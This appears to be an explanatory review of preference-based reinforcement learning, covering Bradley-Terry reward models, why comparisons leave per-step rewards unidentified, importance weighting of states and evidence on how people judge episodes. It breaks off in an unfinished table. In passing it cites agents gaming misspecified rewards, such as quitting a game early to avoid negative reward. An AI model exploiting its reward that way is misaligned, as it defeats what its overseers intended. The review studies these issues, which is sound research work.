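# Learning which states matter from human preferences in reinforcement learning

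## How does an agent learn a reward from comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person watches two short recordings of the agent and picks the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to give behaviour a numerical score, and the agent then learns to act in ways that score highly. The method suits tasks that people can judge but cannot easily put into a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. However, people judge each recording as a whole, so their choices do not show which moments they based them on. Researchers have tried several ways to identify those moments, and nearly all of them start from the same basic method.

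### The terms, in a game of Pong

The arcade game Pong can illustrate the basic terms of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth across a screen, and whoever misses the ball loses a point. The *state* is the situation at one instant, including the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's direction. A single frame doesn't show direction, so for Atari games Christiano and colleagues gave their model four frames at a time. An *action* is one move of the agent's paddle, which can go up, go down or stay still. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. In practice, it is a neural network that gives every possible action a probability. After each action, the game moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, which is 1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 otherwise.

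A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from the start of a game to its end. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as two seconds of a rally. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory or segment, so a game that the agent wins by 21 points to 15 has a return of 6. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general definition, which multiplies the reward at step *h* by γ to the power *h*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less unless γ is 1, which gives the plain sum. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return.

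Reinforcement learning requires a reward. Pong has a score that can serve as one, but most of what people want from a household robot does not, and hand-written reward functions tend to reward unintended behavior. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. A *reward model*, trained on people's comparisons, can supply the reward instead. It is a function, usually another neural network, that assigns a reward to each pair of state and action.

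### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set the pattern that later work follows. They started with an untrained policy and an untrained reward model, then repeated four steps.

1. The agent acts in its environment under the current policy, and the system stores the trajectories.
2. The system cuts pairs of segments from them, each one to two seconds long, and shows each pair to a person as film clips. The person picks one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
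3. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward model so that its predictions agree better with all the answers so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The improved agent acts again and produces new clips.

In their implementation, these steps ran in parallel, without waiting for one another. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the reward for the rest. This makes the method practical, since an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade in full.

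Step 2 asks for comparisons rather than grades because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. It also shows people clips rather than single frames. When the team used single frames on the simulated robots, matching the original performance would have taken significantly more comparisons. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed a while to work out what was going on in even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length their viewing time grew with the length of the clip. The team chose the shortest length at which this was true. Clip length is therefore a compromise based on human attention, which makes each judgement easier but means that one answer covers many states.

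The system also has to choose which pairs to ask a person about. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models (usually three), each on a different random sample of the answers, and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

### From two returns to a probability

Step 3 needs a formula that connects rewards, which nobody observes, to choices, which people do make. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write R̂(σ) for the return that the reward model predicts for a segment σ. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

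$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)+\exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)\right]\right)}.$$

Suppose the reward model predicts a return of 3 for one Pong clip and 1 for another. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that a person will pick the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Equal returns give 0.5, and a difference of 5 gives more than 0.99. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

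The measure of how badly the predictions fit the answers is the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big[\mu(1)\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu(2)\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\Big].$$

Here μ is (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if they chose the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. Pairs that the person declined to compare are excluded. For a clear choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had assigned to that choice. If the person picked the clip with the predicted return of 3, the pair adds −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, to the loss. If they picked the other clip, it adds about 2.13, and the learning algorithm makes a much larger correction. A tie adds least when the two predicted returns are equal.

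The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' returns. Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward. To handle this, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent used them.

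Under the plain formula, the chance of a "wrong" answer approaches zero as the difference in returns grows, but a tired contractor will sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. So they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.88 above to 0.84 and caps predictions at 0.95.

### People and scripted teachers

The people in these experiments were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, and a whole training run took up between half an hour and five hours of their time. On eight simulated robot tasks, about 700 comparisons brought the agents close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of them, but on Qbert the agent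 never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the driving game Enduro, the human-trained agent beat one trained on the true score by the same algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, so these results deserve a little caution.

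Christiano and colleagues also used a program that knows the true reward of the task and always prefers the segment with the higher true return. Later papers call such a program a *scripted teacher*. On all but one of the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On the four-legged "ant" task, the humans did clearly better, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that stood upright.

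Scripted teachers have since become the usual way of testing these methods. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, uses them because a script answers at once and costs nothing, and because researchers can measure exactly how well the trained agent does against the true reward, which isn't available with a real person. A perfect script is not much like a person, so B-Pref adds flaws to it one at a time. One teacher answers according to Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always preferring the higher return. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, or declare near-ties equal. A "myopic" teacher gives more weight to the end of the clip, multiplying each reward by 0.9 for each step it falls before the last, so an event ten steps before the end counts about a third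 as much as one in the final step.

The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested performed well with correct labels but often badly with wrong ones. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, likewise report that existing methods perform substantially worse when the evaluator makes errors on similar trajectories, where a real person would be most likely to make them. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated 100 annotators per task, each with its own random mixture of noise, short-sightedness and mistakes.

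### Online and offline learning

The loop above is *online*, meaning that people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour as it trains. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent soon reached states unlike any in the clips, and there the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same volley went on and on.

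PEBBLE, a popular online algorithm that Lee and colleagues used as a baseline, improves the loop in two ways. Before anyone answers a question, the agent explores on its own and tries to visit as many different states as possible, so that the first clips contain something worth comparing. Whenever the reward model changes, the algorithm also recalculates the rewards for all the agent's stored experience, so the agent can keep learning from old trajectories without using outdated rewards.

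In *offline* learning, the agent trains without interacting with the environment. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) starts from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. People compare clips from these recordings, and the policy also learns only from the recordings, using rewards supplied by the reward model. This is safer because no half-trained robot has to move. In one demonstration, the recordings showed a simulated point travelling between random places in a maze, and the comparisons favoured counter-clockwise motion. The trained policy circled the maze, although no recording contained a full lap.

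### The test environments

Experiments often reuse the same few simulated environments. The Arcade Learning Environment contains dozens of Atari 2600 games, including Pong. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated bodies, such as a walker and a cheetah, nearly all with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) contains 50 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides fixed recordings for offline learning, including maze navigation, running robots, a robot hand and a kitchen.

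Scores on some of these benchmarks need careful reading. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that Meta-World had undergone many undocumented changes, so two papers that use the same task name may not have run the same task. In D4RL, Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in the recordings with zero or another constant, and on many of the tasks the resulting policies did about as well as those trained with the true rewards, or better. High scores on such tasks come from the quality of the recordings, so they are no evidence that a reward model has learned anything.

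### From robots to language models

Learning from preferences predates its use in deep learning. According to Kaufmann et al., Akrour et al. and Cheng et al. independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Fürnkranz et al. gave it a formal framework in 2012. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) cites their work as an example of learning a model of the preferences themselves, where others learned a policy or a reward. Akrour et al. asked people to compare whole trajectories in small problems and assumed a reward built from hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano et al. kept that basic approach and scaled it up with short clips and neural networks. A survey by Wirth et al. from the same year covers the early period, when most methods learned a policy directly from preferences. Reward models have since become the dominant approach.

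Language models then made the method famous under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers train a language model on text, fit a reward model to people's rankings of several answers to the same prompt, and tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The prompt is the state, and the complete answer is the action. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, but one reward now covers the whole answer, regardless of which words made people prefer it.

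### The equally weighted sum

For agents that act step by step, the method as Christiano and colleagues left it contains an assumption that is easy to read past. The predicted return of a segment with *k* steps is

$$\hat R(\sigma)=\hat r(s_1,a_1)+\hat r(s_2,a_2)+\dots+\hat r(s_k,a_k),$$

and every step enters with the same weight. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. Leaving out the discount factor, they write, could amount to treating the person as indifferent to when things happen in a clip, and it would also be reasonable to infer from the data how people discount.

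Learning also weights every step in a clip equally. Suppose the person chose the favoured Pong clip, which had a predicted probability of 0.88. A small increase in the predicted reward of any step in that clip then lowers the loss at the same rate, 0.12 per unit of reward, whether the paddle is meeting the ball or standing idle. A perfect scripted teacher computes its answers from an equally weighted sum of the true rewards, so an experiment with such a teacher cannot show whether people also weight steps equally.

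## Why does a comparison not show which states mattered?

The Bradley-Terry formula adds up the rewards in each clip before comparing them, so many different rewards for individual steps can explain the same choice. For example, in a small maze game, the agent in clip A walks along a corridor, picks up a key and walks on (corridor, key, corridor). In clip B, it stays in the corridor and then hits a wall (corridor, corridor, wall). A person watches both clips and prefers A.

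### One choice, many explanations

Write *c*, *k* and *w* for the rewards that a reward model gives to a corridor step, the key and the wall. The difference between the two returns is

$$\hat R(A)-\hat R(B)=(c+k+c)-(c+c+w)=k-w.$$

Suppose one reward model assigns a reward of 2 to the key and 0 to everything else. The returns are 2 and 0, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 0.88. Another model assigns −2 to the wall and 0 to everything else. The returns are now 0 and −2, and the probability is again 0.88. The two models have the same loss on this pair, and still would if a thousand people compared the same two clips. A key worth 1 and a wall worth −1 fit equally well, as do a key worth 12 and a wall worth 10. The corridor's reward could be anything, because it cancels out when one return is subtracted from the other.

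Agents trained on these models would behave very differently. If the key is worth 2, the agent looks for keys. If the wall is worth −2, the agent avoids walls and has no reason to pick up a key. If the key is worth 12, the wall 10 and the corridor 0, the agent runs into walls whenever no key is nearby.

Verma and Metcalf (2024) explain in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* that when labels are scarce, training selects more or less arbitrarily among the reward models that fit them. The selected model can predict the correct return for each labelled clip but divide it wrongly among the steps, so its predictions are wrong for trajectories that combine those steps in new ways.

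### What training does with one label

Training does settle on some reward, and the gradient of the loss shows which one. The gradient measures how the loss changes when one number in the model changes slightly. Write Δ for the difference between the two returns. Since the person chose A, the loss is

$$L=-\log P=\log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right),\qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta}=-\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=-(1-P).$$

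Each step's reward enters Δ once, with a plus sign if the step belongs to A and a minus sign if it belongs to B. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r_t}=\begin{cases}-(1-P) & \text{for every step } t \text{ in A,}\\ +(1-P) & \text{for every step } t \text{ in B.}\end{cases}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *t*, so, as with the idle paddle in Pong, one label raises the estimated reward for the key step no more than for the corridor steps on either side of it. It also lowers the estimated reward for every step in B by the same amount.

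The learned rewards depend on which frames the model treats as alike. If all rewards start at 0 and 88% of people prefer A, training settles where Δ is 2. If the model stores a single number for "corridor", the two corridor frames in A raise it as much as the two in B lower it, so it stays at 0. The key's reward rises as fast as the wall's falls, and they end at 1 and −1, whether people cared only about the key or only about the wall. If the model instead treats all six frames as unrelated, each frame of A ends at 1/3 and each frame of B at −1/3. The reward is then flat within each clip, and researchers have measured nearly flat learned rewards on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks.

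A neural network falls between these cases. Training it to give one frame a higher reward also raises the reward it gives similar-looking frames. Whether it separates the key from the corridor therefore depends on which other comparisons people have made and which frames the network has learned to treat as similar.

When two things always appear together in the clips, comparisons cannot separate their rewards. If a flash always follows the key, every clip contains both or neither, and only the sum of their rewards affects the predictions. In *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, Zhang and Kashima (2023) found a similar problem in the Atari game BeamRider, where the screen flickers when a ship is destroyed. Their model marked some frames as important even though they could see only flickering in them.

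Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, attribute the problem to training a model on whole segments and then training the policy on the model's outputs for single steps, which may be arbitrary. Their method instead scores each recorded segment as a whole, gives it a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and trains the policy to copy the actions in highly weighted segments. In the maze, the agent would copy every action in A with equal strength. They report better results than established methods on simulated robot tasks, with labels from scripted teachers. These results are a good reason to doubt that an agent always needs accurate step-level rewards, but the method does not identify which state mattered.

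### Which comparisons separate the key from the wall?

A third clip can separate the two explanations. If people compare A with segment C, which is three steps of plain corridor, the difference in returns is *k* − *c*. The model with the valuable key predicts that 88% of people will choose A. The model with the bad wall gives both clips the same return, so it predicts 50%. One person's answer is weak evidence, because a vote for A is quite likely under both models. A hundred answers would make it fairly obvious which model is right.

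Comparing B with C would test *w* − *c*, which is the difference between the other two quantities, so it would make the estimates more precise without revealing anything new. More labels therefore do not always provide new information, and even a thousand more comparisons of A with B would not show whether the key or the wall was responsible.

Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the agent is at a key or a wall. As comparisons accumulate, the estimated weights approach the true ones, but this is guaranteed only for combinations of weights that the compared clips test. If a feature always has the same total in both clips of a pair, the comparisons give no information about its weight. Zhu and colleagues also show that, for any number of comparisons, there is a problem with a single choice and no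 later steps in which an agent that trusts the best-fitting reward does at least 0.1 worse on average than the best policy. Agents do better if they are cautious about actions that the data rarely cover.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that some changes to a language model leave the outcome of every possible comparison the same. Choosing better pairs therefore speeds up learning only about changes that affect the outcome of at least one comparison.

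In the maze, one such change is adding the same amount to *c*, *k* and *w*, because comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the zero point. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero, which picks one reward out of the many that fit. This choice is a convention and is not based on people's answers.

### What could unlimited data settle?

A reward is *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would single it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what comparisons can determine when every pair has been compared infinitely often and people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

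Skalse and colleagues' most favourable result concerns comparisons between all possible fragments of trajectories. These comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur, including the zero point. But the fragments can have different lengths, and one can even be empty. Comparing a single corridor step with an empty clip would show directly whether the step has positive reward, but experimenters don't ask people to make that comparison. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when the fragments have a minimum and maximum length.

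Comparisons between complete trajectories determine less. Suppose every run of the maze starts at the entrance and ends at the exit, and the true reward is 2 for picking up the key. Suppose we then add 2 to the reward whenever the agent arrives at the square in front of the key and subtract 2 whenever it leaves that square. An agent that takes the key now gets 2 on arriving at the square and 2 − 2 = 0 at the key, while an agent that turns back gets 2 and then −2. Every complete run has the same return as before, so the comparisons between them don't change, even though the reward is now 0 at the key and 2 at the square in front of it.

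This change is an example of *potential shaping*. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In the maze, the discount factor γ is 1, the square in front of the key has a potential of 2, and all other states have a potential of 0. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward only up to potential shaping in which all starting states have the same potential, and leave the reward for steps the agent can never reach completely undetermined. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, so a learned reward can be good for training an agent and still assign credit to the wrong state.

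Cutting trajectories into short clips makes them easier for people to judge and shows more about when the reward arrived. For example, a clip that stops at the square in front of the key has a return of 2 under the changed reward and 0 under the true one, so comparing it with a plain corridor clip would distinguish the two rewards.

The third result is that perfectly consistent answers contain less information than noisy ones. If people choose A 88% of the time, the percentage shows how much better A is. A perfect scripted teacher chooses A every time, whether the key is worth 0.1 or 100, so its answers show only the order of the returns.

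In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11, because the gamble is then worth 0.5 on average, but not if the prize is 9, because it is then worth −0.5. But a consistent judge who compares the outcomes ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so the labels are identical.

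Noise in people's choices would, in principle, distinguish the two prizes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would wrongly choose the safe outcome over the prize of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over the prize of 11 about once in 60,000. No realistic experiment could measure that difference, especially since people sometimes press the wrong key. The results for unlimited data are an upper limit on what can be learned from comparisons. Skalse and colleagues warn that real data sets are finite and that people are unlikely to follow the assumed formula exactly.

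Theorists seem to disagree about whether the undetectable constant does any harm. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to the return of every *trajectory* does not change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues consider adding the same amount to every *step*, which raises the return of a long trajectory by more than that of a short one. In their example, an agent on a grid gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so it hurries there. If 2 is added to every step, the agent gets +1 each time and avoids the goal for as long as it can. Comparisons between equally long clips fit both rewards equally well. If all runs have the same length, adding a constant to every step also adds the same amount to every trajectory, so the best policy stays the same. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be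 partly why researchers so often force their tasks to have a fixed length.

Another model of preference replaces the sum of rewards with *regret*, which measures how far each action in a clip falls short of the best action available at that moment. If people do prefer the clip with less regret, unlimited comparisons determine which policies are best, even when the answers contain no noise and runs differ in length. This guarantee is stronger than the summed reward can offer, but it doesn't extend to the reward at each step, because several different step-level rewards can share the same best policies.

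### Adding a weight to each step

So far every step has counted equally. The obvious way to represent the idea that some moments matter more is to give each step an importance weight. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores a segment of *H* steps as

$$\hat R_w(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

and puts this weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the plain one. A step with a weight of 0 has no influence on the predicted choice, and a step with a weight of 2 counts double.

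This makes the model more expressive but also adds an ambiguity. A key with a weight of 1 and a reward of 2 contributes 2 to the score, and so does a key with a weight of 4 and a reward of 0.5. Multiplying the weight by any positive number and dividing the reward by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. The labels can therefore determine at most the product of the two, and only if the comparisons are varied enough to separate the key from everything else. They determine even less if a state's weight can also change from clip to clip, as it can when the model looks at the whole segment before assigning weights.

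How much this matters depends on what the agent is trained on. Suppose the agent learns from the reward alone, without the weight, and the key is four corridor steps away, with each step subtracting 0.5 from the total reward. Fetching the key is worthwhile if its reward is 4 but not if it is 0.5, although both versions explain people's choices equally well. Zhang and Kashima avoid this problem by using the product of weight and reward as the reward of a state, so their agent behaves the same however the product is split. But they measure a state's importance by its weight, so the split still determines which states count as important.

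Something other than the comparisons has to determine how much weight each state gets. Zhang and Kashima add penalties that favour giving sizeable weights to only a few states, while *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* takes its weights from expert demonstrations.

Reward models for language models can have the same problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average reward and a number for how much judgements of it vary. Preferences alone cannot determine both, because the two can grow or shrink together without changing any prediction. The paper proves that two additional "anchor" labels for each individual answer are enough to determine them. Determining an importance weight likewise requires some information about single steps, or an assumption in its place.

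### What does "important" mean?

To check whether a method has found the important states, we need to know what "important" means, and researchers use the word in several senses. The maze example can show how far these differ. Suppose the game lasts three frames, and the first frame of both clips shows a junction where the agent can step to the key or carry on down the corridor. The person values the key at 1 and hitting the wall at −0.5. However, the crash draws more of their attention, so the wall has a weight of 3 in their judgement and the key a weight of only 0.5.

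| State | Reward | Weight in the judgement | Weight × reward | Best minus worst action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction (first frame of A and B) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Corridor after the key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor before the wall | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wall | −0.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |

The weighted scores are 0.5 for A and −1.5 for B, so the person again chooses A with probability 0.88.

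The corridor, including the junction, appears most often, filling four of the six frames. Zhang and Kashima consider defining important states as the most frequent ones, since common states best describe the patterns in the data. They reject this definition because it ignores the task. For example, an agent in a maze may see the goal only once, even though its task is to reach it.

**Size of reward.** The key ranks first by this measure. However, a large reward often marks the moment of success rather than the decisions that led to it. Zhang and Kashima trained agents to copy expert demonstrations of simulated robot tasks. On some tasks, they found that deleting the steps with the largest learned rewards, positive or negative, did little harm to the agent's performance. They prefer to call a state important if it is essential to expert demonstrations.

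The wall ranks first by **weight in the annotator's judgement**, although its reward is only half the size of the key's. This sense is the closest to the question of which states decided a preference. But a large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence, because a state with a weight of 3 and a reward of 0 contributes nothing to the score.

A state can matter because it helps predict what follows. In the corridor frame before the wall, the agent is already running towards it, so anyone who sees that frame can guess the rest. Verma and Metcalf use this sense of "matter". In their example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the important frames are those in which the character lines up to jump off a platform. They point out that a state's value for prediction is not the same as the size of its reward.

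**The cost of a wrong action.** The *action value* Q(*s*, *a*) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. A common measure of importance, which *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) credits to Amir and Amir, is the gap between the best and worst action values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

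At the junction, stepping to the key leads to a return of 1, while carrying on leads to 0 if the agent then stops before the wall. The gap is 1, the largest in the maze. At the key, the gap is 0 because nothing the agent does afterwards can change the return.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average action value, rather than the worst, from the best. Take a state with four possible actions. If three are worth 1 and one is worth 0, the gap between best and worst is 1, but the gap between best and average is only 0.25. If one is worth 1 and three are worth 0, the gap between best and worst is still 1, but the gap between best and average rises to 0.75. Their measure therefore picks out states in which most actions are bad. A self-driving car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little without consequence,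 but in traffic it must brake when the car in front does. In Pong, the state is critical when the ball has almost reached the agent's paddle. When Huang and colleagues showed 72 people six Pong frames, they agreed that only two were critical, so people can recognise this kind of importance, at least in a simple game.

Measuring a state's importance by the gap between its best and worst actions can also give high scores to states where the right choice is obvious. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies this measure to a small version of Pac-Man and finds the highest importance in squares right next to food. Moving away from the food there would be a serious mistake, but hardly anyone needs to be warned about it.

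The senses also differ in what a researcher needs to measure them. Counting states and training a model to predict what comes next require only the recordings. Measuring how much reward a wrong action loses requires a reward function and a policy. None of these measurements requires asking a person what they were looking at, so they are attractive substitutes for the weight each state had in the annotator's judgement. Verma and Metcalf make this substitution, explicitly assuming that the states a model relies on to predict the future are similar to the ones people attend to when they judge a clip. In the maze, that assumption would be wrong, because the person was looking at the crash and the most predictive frame came just before it.

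## Do people weigh every moment equally when they compare?

Importance weights make sense only if some moments of a clip count for more than others in a person's judgement. The plain Bradley-Terry formula assumes that all moments count equally, because it adds up the rewards of all the steps without weighting them. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) let a neural network learn a weight for each step, arguing that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how people evaluate past episodes, and an eye-tracking study of people playing Atari games. Nobody in either line of research was asked to compare two clips of an agent.

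### The worst moment and the last one

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students complete two cold-water trials, one with each hand. In the short trial, the students held a hand in moderately painful 14 °C water for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, but they kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which most of them found less unpleasant but still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied between students. The experimenters then asked the students which trial they wanted to repeat.

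Twenty-two of the 32 participants picked the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and half a minute more. Anyone trying to minimise pain should have picked the short one.

The students also turned a dial to show their discomfort from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was about 8.4 in both trials, and in the last 30 seconds of the long trial it fell by 2.65. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five chose the long trial and six chose the short one. So the preference for more pain came mainly from the students who felt the ending was milder. When the team repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

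Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule. People judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last one, and its duration hardly matters. They also describe an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman that is closer to preference labelling, because people judged somebody else's experience from a record of it. The record was a series of discomfort ratings, one every five minutes, supposedly from a person exposed to something like loud drilling. People judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. Adding up the ratings gives 19 for the first and 15 for the second, which would make the first more unpleasant. Averaging the peak and the end gives 6 and 8, which matches people's judgements. That average accounted for 94% of the variation in the judgements, and duration explained only another 3%.

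Written as importance weights, the peak-end rule puts half the weight on the worst moment, half on the last and none on the rest. These weights depend on the whole episode, because a moment rated 8 is the worst only if no other moment is rated higher. A model that gives each state one fixed weight therefore couldn't express the rule.

The clips people compare are usually the same length, so it does no harm if they ignore duration. It could still do harm if they ignore everything except the peak and the end. Suppose one clip has discomfort ratings of 6-6-6-2 and another has 1-1-1-7. The plain formula ranks the second clip higher because its ratings add up to 10 rather than 20. But someone who judges by the average of the peak and the end would prefer the first, which averages 4 rather than 7.

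It is an open question whether annotators judge this way. The students were recalling their own pain some minutes after they felt it, whereas an annotator watches a robot for a few seconds, often with the two clips side by side, and has much less to forget. Kahneman and colleagues also allow for exceptions to the pattern of peak and end. They suspect that the first moments sometimes dominate, and they mention cases in which only the end counts, such as an episode full of hope that ends in disappointment.

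They also call the preference for the long trial a mistake. They don't believe anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep a hand in the water. Importance weights can therefore describe a judgement accurately without being something an agent should act on. A model that learned the students' weights perfectly would predict their choices well, but an agent trained on its scores would have a reason to follow a bad stretch with a slightly less bad one when it could have stopped.

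### What Atari players look at

In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded four amateur players for 117 hours across 20 Atari games, using a camera to measure their gaze 1,000 times per second. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, or ran at 20 frames per second, rather than the usual 60, if the player held the key down. This let the researchers match every action to the frame that prompted it and measure how long each decision took.

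Kim and colleagues cite this study as showing that players need more time and several eye movements in important states, meaning those that can lead to a large reward or penalty. Zhang and colleagues are more careful, introducing the idea with the word "hypothetically" and illustrating it with two frames from the game Frostbite. In the simple frame, the player looked at one spot and decided in 217 milliseconds. In the complicated one, the player looked around and took 1,158 milliseconds. Two frames are little evidence that the idea holds across 20 games.

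Even if it does hold, a slow decision is a sign that a choice is difficult, not that it is important. A player about to hit a wall may know at once what to do, and a player with three equally good routes may hesitate. The players were also choosing their own next move, whereas an annotator judges a finished clip and can see how things turned out.

The eye-tracking data are better evidence about where in a frame people look than about which moments they weigh most. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to predict the players' gaze and used it to help another imitate their actions, which raised game performance by 115%. Gaze clearly carries information about what matters on the screen at a given instant, but explaining a preference label requires comparing the importance of different instants.

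I think one of their examples applies fairly directly to annotators, if we take it as showing what anyone watching can miss. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road. With the game running at full speed, one player was looking at a red car, and about a fifth of a second later a pink car hit the chicken, too soon for the player to look at it and respond. An event that an annotator misses doesn't affect the label, however large its true reward.

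### Where people and scripts disagree

Kim and colleagues provide evidence from actual comparisons. They labelled pairs of three-second clips themselves and also had a perfect scripted teacher label clips. The tasks were AntMaze (a four-legged "ant" walks to a goal), two locomotion tasks (a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker), and two robot-arm tasks. They describe the disagreement between the human and scripted labels as "quite high" on every task.

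In one AntMaze example, the script used to compare clips did not account for which way the ant was heading. In another pair, it chose the clip in which the ant was closer to the goal, although that ant had flipped over. In a walker clip, it did not account for the robot falling.

Much of this disagreement follows from the written instructions. Annotators had to mark down an ant that was falling or moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other ant, and a walker that was about to fall, even if it had travelled further. The annotators also wrote the paper, so the results don't show what an uninstructed person would have noticed.

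The choice of teacher affected the trained agents. The table gives average scores for three kinds of reward model. The standard model uses only the current state and action, the second also uses earlier steps, and the Preference Transformer adds learned weights. For AntMaze and locomotion, 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

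| Tasks | Standard: script | Standard: people | With memory: script | With memory: people | Preference Transformer: script | Preference Transformer: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
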